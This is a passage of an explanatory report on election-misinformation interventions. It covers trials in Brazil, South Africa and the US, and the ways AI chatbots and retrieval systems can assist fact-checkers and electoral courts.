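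The same Brazilian team tried a version of this in São Paulo during the 2020 mayoral election. They surveyed 1,000 people and offered 575 of them, chosen at random, a free three-month subscription to Folha. A week later they emailed those 575 a warning about false news, with links to Folha's fact-checks and eight steps for spotting a fake. One to two weeks after the email, they asked 731 of the original participants about four false rumours. On average, the treatment group believed about half a rumour fewer than the control group.

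The effect is surprisingly large, since only 66 people activated the subscription and barely half of the treatment group either activated it or opened the email. The experiment was also flawed, because the groups differed somewhat from the start and people in the treatment group were more likely to drop out before the second survey. If those who dropped out were more inclined to believe rumours, the treatment would look more effective than it was.

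The researchers repeated the experiment in early 2022 without either flaw, with 1,037 people in the first survey and 694 in the second. This time they sent only the email. The fall in belief was smaller and just short of statistical significance, but the gap between belief in true and false stories widened significantly. The second experiment is the better guide, and it suggests that a message that costs almost nothing to send has a small benefit over a few weeks.

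### Facts about how voting works

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested inoculation against Brazil's most persistent rumour, electoral fraud. The experiment took place in late February 2023, about seven weeks after the attack on Brasília, with 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. One group read a warning about false claims together with information from Brazil's electoral court (TSE) on how it secures the vote. Another read mainly statements by Bolsonaro's allies accepting the result. A control group read unrelated material.

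| Share of participants who | Control | Allies' statements | Warning and security facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had confidence in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Had confidence in it, among the third most favourable to Bolsonaro | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Believed false statements about the election | 29.4% | 27.3% | 23.6% |

The gains among Bolsonaro's warmest supporters are notable because these people were the most likely to believe in fraud, but more than 70% of them still lacked confidence in the election after reading either text. The researchers measured the effects in Brazil immediately, so the figures don't show how long they lasted. In a parallel American study, only some effects of the security information were still detectable in later surveys.

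Carey and colleagues then ran another American experiment to find out which part of the treatment worked. Belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who read the warning and the facts, and 10.6% among people who read only the facts. Only the version without the warning clearly increased confidence in elections. Among Republicans, the warning made the facts less effective against false claims, possibly because it sounded like the fact-checkers many of them distrust.

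These experiments guaranteed that participants saw the message, but a real voter sees it among many others. Nathan Walter, a communications researcher at Northwestern University, told Scientific American, "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had." The comparison is fair for a single message, but it doesn't cover what happens if people receive accurate information regularly.

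### Six months of fact-checks on WhatsApp

The best evidence on regular exposure to fact-checks comes from a South African study, *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, by Bowles, Croke and colleagues. The organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, about 39 in all. Some participants received a one-sentence summary of each fact-check with a link. Others received a podcast in one of three versions: a full episode of six to eight minutes, a shorter episode, or a full episode with more sympathetic language about why people fall for rumours. A control group received nothing from Africa Check.

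The researchers recruited participants through Facebook from October 2020 to September 2021, and 4,543 completed the final survey. They paid most of the treatment group more for doing well in monthly quizzes about the fact-checks. The rest of the treatment group could earn the same money in quizzes about popular culture, so they had no financial reason to read what Africa Check sent.

People given the fact-check quizzes got better at telling true stories from false ones by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The test used stories that Africa Check had not covered, so participants had learned something they could apply to new stories. Their scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations. People whose quizzes were about popular culture improved little, which suggests that most people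 will not study fact-checks unless they have a reason to.

The one-sentence texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, although recipients clicked on only about 11% of the links. Short texts are convenient for campaigns on WhatsApp because they use little data and can be read without opening another website. People who received the texts or the sympathetic podcasts also said they shared less of what they saw on social media. But participants did not change where they got their news or verify stories more often.

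An improvement of 0.06 is small for six months of work, but it could still matter across millions of people. The WhatsApp deactivation experiments in Brazil would have been too small to detect it. Bowles et al. (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a plan to measure the effects again about nine months after the messages stopped, because a benefit that needs constant renewal costs much more than one that lasts.

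The benefits of media literacy lessons often do not last. Democratic Erosion (2024), a research network, reviewed nine randomised trials of such lessons in poorer countries. Four of the lessons worked, two had no effect and three had mixed results. Only four trials measured effects both immediately and later, and only one of these found an early benefit that lasted. It tested a five-day text-message course in Kenya with around 9,000 participants, and the effects were still present seven to eleven weeks later.

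Longer lessons were no more reliable than short ones. In the Indian state of Bihar, a one-hour lesson in people's homes had no effect on average and made supporters of the ruling party worse at recognising false stories. The review therefore suggests cheap, brief lessons just before an election.

Election authorities often rely on weaker tests. TRE-SE, the electoral court of the Brazilian state of Sergipe, sent 32 people one audio lesson a day over WhatsApp. Afterwards, their stated intention to check whether messages were true had risen by almost 40%. After several lessons about checking messages, people know which answer the court wants, so the increase is weak evidence that they would check a rumour sent by a relative.

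### Do warnings make people doubt true stories?

General warnings can make people doubt real news as well as rumours, and this harm can outweigh the benefit because most stories people see are true. If 2% of the stories a voter sees are false, there are 49 true stories for every false one. A warning that lowers belief in true stories by one percentage point must then lower belief in false ones by 49 points to prevent as many errors as it causes.

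The calculation treats both errors as equally harmful, but falsely believing that the vote was rigged can do more damage than doubting a true report about roadworks. The result also depends on how common falsehoods are. If AI raised their share to 10%, a one-point drop in belief in true stories would cancel out only a nine-point drop in belief in false ones, so general warnings would be easier to justify.

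The trials found little evidence that these interventions make people doubt true stories. In the second São Paulo experiment, the email did not reduce belief in true stories. In South Africa, the improvement came from greater doubt about false stories, with no systematic change in confidence in true ones. However, both tests used only a few true stories and could have missed a drop of one or two points, which the calculation shows would matter. Facts about how voting works avoid much of this risk because they give people accurate information to believe as well as false claims to doubt.

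### What AI changes for fact-checkers

AI can make fact-checkers' work harder by producing many versions of a rumour, but how much harder depends on whether those versions make new claims. The TSE's page published 70 articles in the 26 days between the two rounds of the 2022 election, or nearly three a day. If fact-checkers can check three new claims a day, they can cover 10% of them when 30 appear daily, but only 1% if AI raises that number to 300. If AI instead produces 300 versions of the same 30 claims, software that matches messages by meaning can attach existing verdicts to new versions of the claims already checked, so coverage stays at 10%.

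AI can also take over much of the work of replying. The fact-checking part of the TSE's chatbot received almost 3,000 messages a day in 2022. If a person needed five minutes to answer each, the court would have needed about 31 full-time staff. Sorting reports also takes time. The TSE's *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* says that the public sent 5,250 alerts about electoral disinformation between June and October 2024, and staff set aside 1,972 of them because they lacked basic information or fell outside the programme's scope. A language model could immediately ask the sender for any missing details.

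Fact-checkers in Latin America have begun to use assistants that search a collection of trusted documents and write a reply based on what they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The Brazilian agency Aos Fatos, for example, has added a language model to its chatbot Fátima, which answers from the agency's archive. *Do juridiquês à linguagem simples* (Flexa and Castro, 2025) describes a project to build such an assistant on WhatsApp to explain Brazil's election rules in plain language. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but it can't supply a verdict on a rumour that nobody has checked yet.

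The TSE itself has been cautious. In September 2026, less than two weeks before the first round, it introduced an AI assistant called ChatVote on its website and its voter app, e-Título, according to *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições* (Peduzzi, 2026). Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026) lists polling places, absences, biometric registration and the election calendar among the assistant's subjects. Questions on these subjects have official answers, so mistakes are easier to prevent and to notice than in a reply about a candidate's record.

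Mistakes matter more as an assistant gains users. In early 2026, ITS Rio found factual errors in about 4% of general chatbots' answers. If an official assistant had the same error rate and each of the 6.2 million people who used the TSE's chatbot in 2022 asked it one question, about 248,000 people would receive a wrong answer from the electoral court. A good retrieval system should do better, but the court would need to test it on real voters' questions, including short and badly spelled ones.

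### AI that writes warnings or argues with believers

AI can also write the warnings. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters that compared AI-written messages about election rumours, with and without human review. The messages reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week. Election officials could use this method to prepare a reply to a new rumour in minutes, though they would still need someone to check the facts about their own voting system.

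Conversation may be more persuasive than an ordinary fact-check. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. An ordinary fact-check can't respond to each person's reasons. A man who thinks the voting machines are rigged because of a video from his town gets a general article about encryption, while a chatbot can explain that particular video.

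The participants had agreed to talk with the chatbot and explain themselves in detail. In the South African trial, by contrast, people learned little from free fact-checks unless they could earn money by reading them. So an AI fact-checker on WhatsApp would probably help people who were already unsure much more than it would help committed believers, who rarely ask. But unlike a campaign's chatbot, it would be talking to people who wanted an answer.

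### Keeping up with more false content

Individual fact-checks depend most on human labour. Someone still has to phone the hospital, find the original footage or ask the court for a document, and AI can speed up only part of this. When volume rises, fact-checkers can choose claims that many people have received, but they then miss rumours that spread in small towns. In-home lessons are also limited by staff, and the Indian results give little reason to pay for more of them.

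Explaining how voting works takes much less work per rumour than fact-checking. The TSE sorted the false stories of 2022 into three groups: claims of fraud, attacks on the electoral courts, and calls for undemocratic action. Some had circulated in earlier years. One clear account of how officials test the machines can answer many videos about rigged machines, including AI-generated videos made later. The court can prepare the account months before the campaign and send it again when the rumours return.

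Such an account can't help with an unexpected false story about a candidate, like the fake Macri video in Buenos Aires. Countering one depends on how quickly a trusted person can reply and how many voters the reply reaches. The TSE's apps sent notifications to more than 40 million people in 2022, far more than its chatbot reached, and could deliver a correction about polling hours or a fake court order almost at once. But a court that sent voters messages defending one candidate would seem to be campaigning, so corrections about candidates would still have to come from the candidates, journalists, or relatives willing to post them in the family group.
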